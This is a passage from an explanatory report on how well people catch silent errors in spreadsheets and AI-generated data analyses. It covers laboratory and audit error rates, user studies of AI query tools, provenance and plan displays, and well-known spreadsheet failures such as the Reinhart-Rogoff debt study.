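Kale eliminated four of these errors, and each difference was statistically significant. But Kale's users did not write significantly more correct formulas overall once the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests.

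Kale failed where its restrictions didn't fit the task. To average part of a row, users had to list the cells one by one, so the average left out the new project just as a range would have. When two participants had to swap the pay rates of two jobs, they moved the rows and exchanged the job titles, but Kale's formulas followed the original rows and kept using the old rates. The formulas still referred to the same data, as designed, but these users wanted the data now in the same place.

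The restrictions may be acceptable for many existing spreadsheets. The researchers converted all 60 they tried, in an average of 18 minutes each. However, they left out spreadsheets with formulas that refer to other sheets, and they did not translate functions that Kale lacks.

The error rates in the study are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to cause these problems. An AI assistant could also break a range by inserting a row into a workbook, but the study doesn't show how often that happens because the researchers barred participants from using AI tools.

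## What human reviewers catch

Automatic checks often miss a total based on the wrong definition of revenue, but a person who knows the right one might notice the error. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how often people notice such errors in spreadsheets. Their results are useful here because wrong formulas, like wrong queries, usually cause silent errors.

### Error rates in spreadsheets

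*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people make mistakes in about 1–5% of simple but nontrivial mental tasks, such as writing a formula or a line of code. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and an average of 3.9% of their cells contained an error. In four large collections of software inspections, inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code, so spreadsheet users are nearly as accurate as programmers.

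Early audits of spreadsheets in actual use gave mixed results. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) combines seven audits, which together found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets. But 273 of those spreadsheets came from a single 1992 audit that reported only errors large enough to require extra tax payments. In the audits from 1997 onward, which generally used better methods, 91% of 54 spreadsheets had errors. In the 2016 review, 94% of 85 closely inspected spreadsheets did. The audited spreadsheets may not be typical, since organizations are more likely to pay for an audit of a large or important spreadsheet.

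Some of these auditors also counted individual cells and found errors in 0.4% to 2.5% of them. These rates are below the laboratory average, perhaps because the developers had already corrected some mistakes or the auditors missed some.

One experiment found no significant difference in error rates among undergraduates, MBA students with little spreadsheet experience, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of it.

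### How small error rates add up

If each cell has the same chance *e* of containing an error, the chance that all *n* cells are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

For 20 cells at the average rate of 3.9%, this gives 1 − 0.961²⁰, or about 55%.

| Number of cells | 1% error rate | 3.9% error rate | 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
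| 10 | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 55% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% | 99% |

Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, applies this reasoning only to formulas that someone wrote separately. A formula copied down a hundred rows counts once, because whoever wrote it had only one chance to get the logic wrong.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they probably cluster. Someone who misunderstands the task may get several cells wrong, while someone else gets them all right. At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more spreadsheets free of errors. The laboratory results are consistent with this. Most of the spreadsheets had 25 to 50 cells. At that size, the formula predicts that 63% to 86% would contain an error, but only 51% did. The comparison is rough because the two averages may not cover the same experiments.

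### How many errors inspectors find

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In the experiments Panko described in 2008, individuals who inspected every cell found 50–60% of the planted errors. The later review gives an average of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

The formula can include this review. If an inspector finds a share *d* of the errors and fixes them without adding new ones, the error rate per cell falls to *e* × (1 − *d*):

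P(at least one error remains) = 1 − (1 − *e* × (1 − *d*))ⁿ

A single careful review reduces the risk of having at least one wrong cell far more in a small spreadsheet than in a large one. If 3.9% of cells are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the risk falls from 55% to 27% for 20 cells, but only from 98% to 79% for 100 cells.

Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. In a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, 65 people with an average of almost seven years of spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. They found 37% on average. Anderson also ran 11 auditing programs, which flag suspicious cells, on the same spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, list the results, including these:

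| Planted error | Found by people | Found by software |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Range is incorrect | 57% | 9% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Formula sums values it should not | 17% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |

The auditing software looks useful alongside human reviewers in this table, but results from planted errors can be misleading. Researchers tend to plant errors that are easy to define, and these may resemble those the software looks for.

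Aurigemma and Panko tested reviewers on errors that people had made by accident. Business students had built two-year income forecasts from a written description, and 44 of their spreadsheets contained 97 errors. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it had any errors. They found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%, which is close to the rate at which reviewers find planted errors.

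The auditing software almost never helped. Five people, given a list of where the errors were, ran Excel's own error checker and Spreadsheet Professional. They only had to judge whether each program had flagged each error helpfully. They recorded 5 helpful flags out of 970 opportunities, and the same person recorded all 5.

Most of the errors were planning errors, in which the student had the wrong calculation in mind before typing. The inspectors found 48% of these, compared with 69% of execution errors, in which the student had the right plan but entered it incorrectly. The software can miss a planning error because the resulting formula can still be consistent.

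Powell, Baker and Lawson found the opposite when they inspected 50 spreadsheets from real organizations, using software first and then reading the remaining formulas. Reading accounted for only 17.8% of the errors they found. They also used software that maps a spreadsheet's structure, which Aurigemma and Panko didn't test. However, they spent an average of just over three hours on each spreadsheet and didn't talk to the people who had built them, so they may have missed many planning errors, which their percentages would not include.

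### When AI writes the formulas

AI can reduce typing slips, but *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), an analysis of public spreadsheet disasters, points out that a wrong AI-generated formula may be wrong everywhere someone reuses it. It also warns that people find hidden structure harder to inspect when they don't understand the formulas AI has generated.

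Fewer execution errors would not necessarily make review more effective. If AI made the same planning errors as the students did in their forecasts but no execution errors, the inspectors' detection rate would fall from 56% to 48%. They would still miss about 42 errors, almost as many as before.

Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, tested about 20 models on FLARE, a set of spreadsheet tasks. One task, pricing the construction of a wall, came from an earlier experiment in which 35% of undergraduates' spreadsheets contained an error. Sixteen of the models gave the right prices, but some may have seen the task in training, since it had been in the research literature for decades.

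Thorne also had the models look for errors. In a simple profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors, the best model found all 12 and the worst found 2. The stronger models were good at spotting faulty logic, but many overlooked obvious typing errors, such as a price of 50 instead of 500. On a harder set of formulas for classifying triangles, the best score was 3 out of 8, and no model noticed that two formulas returned the wrong side. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

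People may also check less when an assistant does more of the work. In *TableTalk* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), 20 spreadsheet users each built two spreadsheets, one with Excel's Copilot and one with an experimental agent, also called TableTalk, that suggests and carries out each step. They did little testing or debugging with either tool, but other spreadsheet users later found formula errors in the results from both. Participants spent 112 fewer seconds thinking about the next step or verifying suggestions with TableTalk than with Copilot.

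One participant wanted the sheet to display "Excellent" for a grade of 100% and kept restating the request without inspecting the formula. The agent had changed the formula, but the values in the column stayed the same, so the participant didn't notice.

The researchers concluded that participants relied too heavily on the AI, but the time limit is another possible explanation. Participants had 15 minutes for tasks too long to finish, so they had little reason to stop and test. The researchers did not plant errors, so the study gives no detection rate.

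### A test with marketing and sales staff

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether business users could find flaws when they were actively looking for them. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least monthly, and had no professional experience in programming or data science. They were realistic users of a data agent, and 18 of the 26 said they used tools such as ChatGPT to analyze data daily or weekly.

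In the first survey, ten people reviewed AI-written answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. They saw a plain-language description of the methods and results, but not the code. Virk and Liu checked each description against the code and corrected it where necessary, so a careful reader could find the flaws without knowing how to program.

The researchers also gave participants good reasons to be careful:

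- A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some may be hard to notice.
- Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings.
- The three best performers received a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment.

Even so, the ten marketing and sales professionals did not consistently catch any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of them, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. One question asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tested only $1,000, and five of the ten people noticed. Another answer explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most of the group missed that.

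Participants found valid flaws, including technical ones. But they often discussed the method in general terms instead of examining each step, and some of their criticisms were wrong. For example, one participant thought the AI should have used more data to test its model than to train it.

In the second survey, Virk and Liu tried to make the flaws easier to see. They divided each description into clearly separated steps. In half of the answers, they also listed two alternatives to each of the AI's choices. Eighteen new participants each reviewed four answers in each format. The clearest effect was on the pricing flaw:

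| Format of the AI's answer | People who noticed the pricing flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Separate steps seem to have helped here, while the alternatives may have been a distraction. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical or focused too much on methods. But on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the alternatives had little to do with those flaws. Seeing alternatives may have encouraged people to think more critically.

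The samples are too small to show whether the format made a difference. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least as large as the one between 5 of 10 and 8 of 9 would occur by chance about 14% of the time if the format had no effect. The second survey also used newly generated answers, so the format wasn't the only thing that changed.

Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, wrote the answers. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily be better at noticing the ones that remained. Most of the flaws were poor choices of method rather than faulty joins or filters. The pricing flaw is closest to a silent error in a data transformation, because the AI answered a narrower question than the one asked.

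### People who can read the query

Reviewers who know SQL can inspect the query. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, 20 analysts and graduate students each answered 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark. Ten used an AI system based on GPT-4o that showed them an editable query, and ten wrote their own SQL.

The AI group was 31% faster per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for the other group. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one session in which the system kept timing out. Without that session, the AI group's score was 50%.

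In both groups, most wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. This was true of 34 of the AI group's 65 wrong answers and 26 of the other group's 43. Excluding participants who submitted no answer, the shares are almost identical, at 63% and 62%. Plausible wrong answers are therefore also common when people write SQL by hand.

One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people using AI submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors with the last name Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. Anyone who had looked at the list of matching names could have spotted the problem, but it wasn't visible from the count alone.

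Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. Recordings of four people in the AI group include 23 tasks on which they said something positive about their progress or result. They got 10 of those wrong. People who wrote their own SQL got 26 of 75 such tasks wrong.

These results don't show how often users catch a silently wrong query, because the system did not record the AI's first query or the user's edits. A correct final answer could mean the AI was right from the start or the user fixed its mistake, and a wrong one could mean the user broke a correct query. The researchers recommend planting wrong queries in both kinds of interface and counting how many users catch them.

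Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, asked 90 people to assess ten AI statements about website visits. Four were wrong because of a missing filter or a misread value. Participants saw the statements with no explanation, with code, or with citations that showed the steps behind each figure. Those who saw citations rated the wrong statements as less accurate than the other two groups did. These ratings can't be converted into a share of errors caught, because a person may give a figure a lower rating and still use it.

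### Plausible figures and overconfidence

Many people check a result by asking whether it looks reasonable. Panko (2000) calls this a "whiskey cure", a popular remedy that does little good. The check is still worth doing because it takes seconds and can expose an absurd figure. If the shop's sales came out at $27,000, the owner would know something was wrong. But $180, $220 and $270 are all believable, so the check can't distinguish between them.

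Although plausibility explains why people don't start looking for errors, it doesn't explain why they miss errors while looking. In Virk and Liu's study, half of the first group overlooked that the AI had tested only one price in the pricing analysis, even though the description of the analysis included this fact and participants knew that the answers probably contained mistakes.

Overconfidence is another possible cause. In one experiment, students who had just built a spreadsheet estimated the chance that they had made an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of them had made one. When the researchers later asked who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands.

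A lack of feedback could explain this, because people remember the errors they find and fix but can't count the ones they miss. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people, who used an AI diagram tool less after seeing it make more errors. Users don't see silent errors, so these errors give them no such reason to become more cautious.

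Virk and Liu argue that overconfidence can't explain their results, because they had warned participants and paid the best performers extra. They think instead that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting, and that some don't want to engage with the details. Their argument against overconfidence is convincing if overconfidence means trusting the AI too much, but a person can distrust the AI and still be too confident in their own review of its work.

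### Errors of omission

Virk and Liu's participants were more likely to notice a faulty step than a missing one. None of them pointed out the variables the AI should have added to help predict sales. Panko likewise estimated in 2008 that inspectors catch 85–99% of typing and pointing slips, 40–60% of formula errors, and almost none of the errors in a spreadsheet's overall design, which include omissions. These figures are rough, and Anderson's participants found only 32% of typing errors in the data.

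AI reviewers may have the same weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information.

Anderson's experiment seems to contradict this, because people found the formula with a missing variable more often than any other error. The inspectors may have noticed the omission because the variable was still visible elsewhere on the sheet. An explanation of a sales peak that leaves out holidays contains no such clue.

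If so, a written definition of revenue should also help human reviewers, because they could check the query against each condition instead of thinking of completed orders on their own.

### The time a proper check takes

Software companies use teams of reviewers because individuals miss many errors. Panko (2008) reports that one inspector finds 40–60% of the errors in a program and a group finds 70–80%. If three inspectors each found half of the errors independently, together they would find 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Real groups do worse, probably because their members tend to miss the same difficult errors.

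Aurigemma and Panko report that a commercial spreadsheet inspection needs three to five people for an average of about 50 hours each, or 150 to 250 hours in total. That may be reasonable for a model behind a major investment, but not for a figure someone needs the same day.

Everyday checking is much less thorough. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. People may overstate how often they check, and an online search can't confirm a company's private sales figures.

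Reading the code is more useful but slow. Software inspectors can cover only 100 to 200 lines an hour before their detection rate falls sharply. At that pace, a 30-line query takes 9 to 18 minutes to review, though an AI system may write it in seconds. Someone who requests ten such queries a day would spend an hour and a half to three hours checking them, and might still miss about half of the errors.

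## Showing where an answer came from

A person who receives only the figure $550 has almost nothing to check. Provenance is the record of which data and operations produced a result, and a system can display it beside the figure. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of systems that answer questions from tables, distinguishes two kinds of provenance. Data provenance covers the data and how they move through an analysis, while analytical provenance covers the operations and how they fit together.

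The shop's inflated total, from the query that joined `orders` to `items`, is a useful test of what each kind of display could reveal:

| Display | For the $550 total | What the owner could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Source rows | Seven rows, three of them for order 1 | The total counts some orders more than once |
| Operations | Join `orders` to `items`, then add up `amount` | The sum comes after a join it doesn't need |
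| Assumptions | Orders count whatever their status | Pending orders are in the total |
| Intermediate tables | Four rows before the join, seven after it | The join changed what a row stands for |

An agent that logs its operations, as RADAR does, already has much of the information needed to show where an answer came from. It is less clear whether people catch more errors when they can see this information.

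### The rows behind a figure

Row-level provenance links a result to the individual source rows that contributed to it. If the owner clicks on the $550, the display could list them:

| Order | Item | Amount added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100 |
| 1 | 2 | $100 |
| 1 | 3 | $100 |
| 2 | 4 | $50 |
| 3 | 5 | $80 |
| 3 | 6 | $80 |
| 4 | 7 | $40 |

Order 1 appears three times, and its $100 counts each time. The owner can see this without knowing any SQL.

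Database researchers have a formal version called semiring provenance, which Liang and colleagues mention as a way to track how a result depends on labelled records. Each source row gets a label, here *o₁* for order 1, *i₁* for item 1 and so on. A join multiplies the labels of the rows it combines, and a sum adds the results:

total = 100*o₁*(*i₁* + *i₂* + *i₃*) + 50*o₂i₄* + 80*o₃*(*i₅* + *i₆*) + 40*o₄i₇*

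With every label equal to 1, the total is 550. Setting *i₂* to 0, as if someone had deleted item 2, lowers it to 450. But the `orders` table hasn't changed, so its total shouldn't change either. This test exposes the fan-out even if nobody knows the right total.

Row-level provenance is less useful for finding lost rows. When the owner wanted every order that wasn't pending, the filter `status <> 'pending'` returned $180 instead of $220. The $180 comes from orders 1 and 3, which both belong in the total. Order 4 has no status, so the filter excluded it, and it doesn't appear in the provenance either. A display would also have to show the excluded rows to reveal the error.

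A list of source rows can also be too long to check, because a company's total may come from millions of rows. A short summary such as "7 rows from 4 orders" would be easier to check.

### Writing the plan down first

A display of the finished query shows what the system did, but not what it meant to do. Dutta and Moharir propose that the system also write an execution contract, a short structured record of the calculation it intends to perform. Their example is the question, described earlier, about regional revenue per active customer. The contract lists:

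- the tables, `customers` and `revenue`
- the key that joins them, `customer_id`
- the filters for active customers, non-trial accounts and last quarter
- the grouping, by customer region
- the metric, total revenue divided by the number of distinct customers
- the order of the operations

A checker can then compare the contract with the SQL before the query runs. Suppose the shop's owner asks for the total of completed orders, and the system plans correctly but writes a query with an unnecessary join, which would return $460 instead of $180:

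| Part | Contract | Generated SQL | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | `orders` | `orders`, `items` | No |
| Join key | None | `order_id` | No |
| Filter | `status = 'completed'` | `status = 'completed'` | Yes |
| Grouping | None | None | Yes |
| Metric | `SUM(amount)` | `SUM(amount)` | Yes |

The checker would reject this query. But if the owner had also asked for the number of items, the contract would have listed both tables and the join, and the inflated sum could have passed. If the contract also stated the grain of each sum, here one row per order, the checker would catch the error.

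Dutta and Moharir's own example also doesn't define "last quarter" or specify the type of join. An inner join would drop active customers who bought nothing and so raise the average.

By default, the system writes the contract before it sees any data values. Otherwise it could look at a result first and then produce a plausible account of a calculation it had never planned. For tasks that require looking at the values, such as finding outliers or duplicates, the contract should record why the system needed access and how the values changed the plan. Dutta and Moharir did not test whether this rule reduces errors.

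### Correct answers from calculations that failed the checks

One test of contracts used 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The model wrote SQL under three conditions: directly, after a plain-language summary of the planned operations, or after a contract. A program compared the joins, filters, grouping and other operations in each query with those in the benchmark's reference query. In the third condition, it also compared the query with the contract.

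| Out of 100 questions | SQL directly | Summary first | Contract first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that ran | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Calculations that passed the checks | 39 | 43 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Correct answers whose calculation failed | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Share of correct answers (CAIT rate) | 55% | 59% | 46% |
| 95% confidence interval | 32–77% | 36–79% | 26–67% |

Between 46% and 59% of the correct answers came from calculations that failed the checks. These percentages represent only 11 to 13 cases per condition, and the intervals overlap too much to show that contracts help. The reference queries are also unreliable, because more than half of the questions in this set contain errors.

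The checker can also reject a correct query written in an unfamiliar way. For example, `AVG(amount)` and `SUM(amount) / COUNT(amount)` calculate the same average with different operations. Dutta and Moharir therefore caution that the CAIT rate includes both real mismatches and calculations the checker could not confirm.

The table also shows that, in this trial, calculations that passed the checks were no more likely to give a correct answer than those that ran but failed them. Across the three conditions, 31 of the 122 that passed (25%) gave a correct answer, compared with 35 of the 127 that failed (28%). Errors in the benchmark probably explain part of this, and the checks may have missed errors that don't change a query's structure.

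In workplace use there is no reference query, so a checker could only compare the contract with the SQL. If both misinterpret the request in the same way, they will match. The contract then helps only if someone who knows what the owner meant reads it.

### Explanations that match the code

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the code does, and a model's own description may not be faithful. In the summary-first condition, 83 queries ran, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary. The contract-first condition had no such gap, although Dutta and Moharir also mention queries that did not match their contracts.

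A program can avoid the problem by deriving the explanation from the query itself. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, describe a system called STEPS that does this in three stages:

1. It splits the query into clauses according to the grammar of SQL.
2. It translates each clause with fixed rules, so that `SELECT` becomes "Return" and `ORDER BY` becomes "Sort the records based on".
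3. It puts the translated clauses in the order in which the database carries them out.

For the $460 query, the explanation might read:

1. Merge the data in `orders` and `items`.
2. Keep the records where the status is "completed".
3. Return the sum of the amounts.

The rules translate every clause, so the explanation includes the join even if the model's own summary would have left it out. But someone unfamiliar with databases may not realize that merging the tables repeats orders. In a pilot test of the STEPS interface, three participants had trouble understanding joins from the text alone. A later system, SQLucid (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024), therefore lets users click on a step to see the table it produces. In the shop example, clicking on the first step would show seven rows. SQLucid runs each step on the whole database because an earlier tool that used a small sample confused people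 when the results didn't match.

Users of both systems can correct a step by rewriting it. In one of the SQLucid paper's examples, a user asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022. One step in the explanation keeps only the records from January, and no step mentions the year. The user changes the months and adds the year, and the system rewrites the query.

### How well people used the explanations

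A user study tested each system on tasks from the Spider benchmark. Participants tried up to eight tasks in ten minutes with each of three tools. The two older tools were DIY, which lets users change parts of a query through drop-down menus, and MISP, which gives them multiple-choice questions.

| Study | Participants | Step-by-step explanations | DIY | MISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS | 24 | 86% | 68% | 57% |
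| SQLucid | 30 | 85% | 67% | 56% |

Each percentage is the share of finished tasks with a correct query. People who had never used SQL did about as well as experts with either system. About one in seven queries that participants accepted was wrong.

The SQLucid study's results can be used to estimate roughly how many errors users caught. The first query was wrong in about 52% of the tasks, and 15% of the finished tasks ended with a wrong query. If the finished tasks were typical, users found and fixed (52 − 15) ÷ 52, or about 71%, of the wrong queries, compared with about 37% for DIY. Users may have skipped the hardest tasks, so the true rates could be lower. Some of SQLucid's advantage comes from easier editing, since DIY users who noticed an error might not have been able to correct it.

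These conditions were favorable in other ways. The participants were university students with a written description of each task, so they didn't need to know any unwritten business rules. The model was wrong about half the time, which gave them a reason to check every query. People using a current model will see far fewer errors and may read the steps less carefully.

The STEPS paper also reports 97.9% accuracy with a simulated user, a program that had the correct query and used it to find every error. This result measures how well the system applies corrections, not how well people notice mistakes.

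### More detail and more confidence

To find out which features mattered, the SQLucid researchers had eight people use four versions of the system:

| Version | Tasks finished, out of 8 | Finished tasks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| With highlighting of the relevant data | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| With intermediate tables | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| With both | 6.4 | 84.3% |

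The extra features made people faster, but accuracy rose by only 2.7 percentage points. Because people finished more tasks with the fullest version, they still accepted about one wrong query per session, as they did with the simplest version. Their confidence differed significantly between versions and was highest with the fullest. One participant said the intermediate results gave them confidence about the outcome.

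Greater confidence is reasonable if accuracy also rises. This study had too few participants to show whether confidence rose too much, but it shows why a study of provenance displays should measure how often people accept wrong answers, as well as how satisfied they are. The survey *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) warns that an explanation's design may affect how credible a result seems without making it more correct. Virk and Liu cite earlier research in which even incorrect explanations made people rely more on AI recommendations.

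### Helper columns in spreadsheets

*COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar tool for AI-generated spreadsheet columns. ColDeco describes the calculation in words and can split it into helper columns, each showing one intermediate step. It also groups rows that the calculation treats alike and shows one example from each group. For example, if a formula that builds initials from first, middle and last names returns nothing for people without a middle name, those rows form a separate group, so the error is visible even if the first few rows look right.

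In a test, 24 spreadsheet users each checked two correct calculations and two with errors that affected only a few rows. They had up to seven minutes per task and could not use the helper columns for half of the tasks.

Participants judged the correct calculations well, with 43 right verdicts out of 48. They did much worse on the faulty ones:

| Faulty calculation | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Ran out of time |
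|---|---|---|---|
| TV shows, with helper columns | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| TV shows, without helper columns | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Book prices, both versions | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 16 |

Participants diagnosed the faulty calculations correctly in only 20 of 48 attempts (42%).

For the TV shows, people did worse with helper columns than without them, although the difference in wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant. The error was in the last branch of a long formula, and participants had to split the formula four times to reach it. They were also less confident with the helper columns, so extra detail doesn't always raise confidence. Yet participants rated the columns 4.5 out of 5 for inspecting values. Ferdowsi and colleagues think people would do better without the time limit. This is plausible because a third of the attempts ran out of time, but people often work under time pressure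 in their jobs too.

The study had no group with an ordinary spreadsheet, so it can't show whether ColDeco as a whole helps.

### Editable assumptions and plans

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) tested displays for longer analyses. One version of the tool showed assumptions and code for one step at a time. Another showed all the assumptions, then a plan, then the code. Users could edit each part. A third version worked like an ordinary chatbot.

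The 18 participants knew Python and regularly analyzed data. Each completed six tasks, and the researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. In one, the AI had to find the top five products by Nivea but overlooked the company's sub-brands. Participants knew they were responsible for finding mistakes, and the experimenter gave them a hint when they declared a task finished too early.

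Participants needed a hint in 31 of the 108 attempts: 13 with the chatbot, 10 with the version that showed all the assumptions together, and 8 with the step-by-step version. They needed fewer hints with the two new displays, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). They did find verification significantly easier with both new displays than with the chatbot.

After the hints, only seven attempts still failed. These users could usually fix an error once they knew about it, so noticing it was the harder part. One participant said being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical, whereas with the chatbot they would "just go with it".

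Newer tools show more of this information before they calculate. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested the prototype for the plan mode in Excel's Copilot with 24 spreadsheet users. The prototype asks clarifying questions, then shows a plan of up to seven steps, including any assumptions it made about unanswered questions. Participants preferred it to working without a plan, but their finished workbooks were similar either way. Fourteen praised the ability to edit the plan. Ten changed the first plan in some way, including through the chat, but only two edited the plan directly.

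The study used open-ended tasks, such as making a budget or choosing a movie, so it did not measure error detection. The plan also leaves out technical details by design. It could show that the system will count pending orders, but probably not that the system will join two tables on the wrong key.

*AdaLens* (2026) presents a display for long-running agents. The display arranges the analysis as a storyline, links findings to the data behind them, and lets the analyst pause or redirect individual lines of work. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) examines how ten scientists checked an AI system's work, but notes that its counts of their actions do not measure whether they successfully detected errors. Better evidence would come from planting silent errors in such tools and counting how many of the errors users find.

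### Accurate displays of the wrong calculation

A display can show accurately where an answer came from without revealing that the system misread the request. Suppose the owner asks for total revenue, meaning revenue from completed orders only, and the system adds up all four orders. The source rows are real, each appears once, and the explanation correctly describes a sum over `orders`, so nothing in the display conflicts with the $270 result.

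The choice of columns can make a missing filter harder to notice. ColDeco's view of example rows shows only the columns that the calculation uses. A similar display for the shop would leave out `status`, the best clue that a filter is missing, because the faulty query never uses it. An explicit assumption, such as "includes one pending order and one with no status", would be more helpful.

Knowing the tool well doesn't remove the problem. When SQLucid's first author used the system on 100 tasks, five failed because of a misunderstanding. In one, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database contained "France". The explanation of that filter would sound right to anyone who hadn't looked at the values. Virk and Liu's participants likewise missed serious flaws in descriptions that the researchers had checked against the code.

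Displays should work better when the error is a conflict between two things the reader can see. In one statement that Law and colleagues tested, the AI wrote that the United States had over 2,000 times as many website sessions as Colombia, although the code had calculated 1,844. A link from the claim to the calculated value lets the reader see that mistake without knowing what the user meant.

Showing where an answer came from also helps only if people look. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners who made charts with AI, recorded only three attempts to verify data in 60 sessions. It recommends showing independently calculated views of the same data side by side. The shop's system could print the inflated $550 next to $270, the total of the `orders` table on its own, so that the owner would see the conflict without clicking on anything. But if the system's only mistake were including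 all orders when the owner wanted completed ones, both figures would be $270, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look more reliable.

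## How wrong figures spread and how they can be held back

Every check described so far misses some errors, so organizations also need to limit the harm from wrong figures that get through. Public accounts of spreadsheet failures show how these figures spread, and newer systems for data agents offer ways to contain them.

### What 121 spreadsheet failures show

In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) classified 121 failures from 1995 to 2026, using a list of "horror stories" that the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) has kept for two decades. Ordinary mistakes account for 71: 35 formula errors, 19 data entry errors and 17 errors in moving or rearranging data. In another 32 cases, the calculation may have been right and the harm came from something else, such as hidden rows that exposed personal details.

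The list relies largely on press reports, so a failure appears only if it was serious or embarrassing enough to become public and someone traced it to a spreadsheet. The list omits errors that a colleague caught in time and errors that nobody noticed, so it can't show how common spreadsheet errors are. It also can't show whether failures are becoming more frequent. The number of cases rose from 16 before 2010 to 42 since 2020, but Thorne and Collins made a special effort to add recent ones.

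They conclude that the harm depends less on the size of an error than on the importance of the decision that relies on it. In 2018, a £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, an already fragile British drinks company. A similar error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, led to the discovery of about $330,000 in unexpected revenue. The list is not a full test of this conclusion because it leaves out errors in important spreadsheets that someone corrected in time.

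Errors also do more harm when nobody checks the result against anything else. The cryptocurrency company Crypto.com sent a customer A$10.5 million because someone had entered an account number as the refund amount. The company didn't notice for seven months. In Edinburgh, an error in the ventilation design for a children's hospital stayed in a spreadsheet for eight years, and the finished building needed £16 million of further work before it could safely open.

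### An average that left out five countries

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on government debt and economic growth in 20 advanced economies. They reported that growth between 1946 and 2009 averaged about 3% to 4% a year at lower levels of debt, but −0.1% when debt exceeded 90% of a country's annual output.

One formula left out the first five countries in the alphabet: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This error became famous, but it explains only a small part of the difference between the published figure and later ones. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, worked through the corrections, while Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, calculated their own average:

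| Version of the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| After filling in some blank cells | 0.0% |
| After adding the five countries | 0.3% |
| After adding two missing years for New Zealand | 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on the source of its growth data |
| Herndon and colleagues' version | 2.2% |

In the last version, Herndon and colleagues also gave each year of high debt equal weight, whereas Reinhart and Rogoff had given each country equal weight. The two readings of the shop's average order value differed in the same way. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the formula error but still argued that high debt goes with slower growth, partly because their medians had changed less than their averages.

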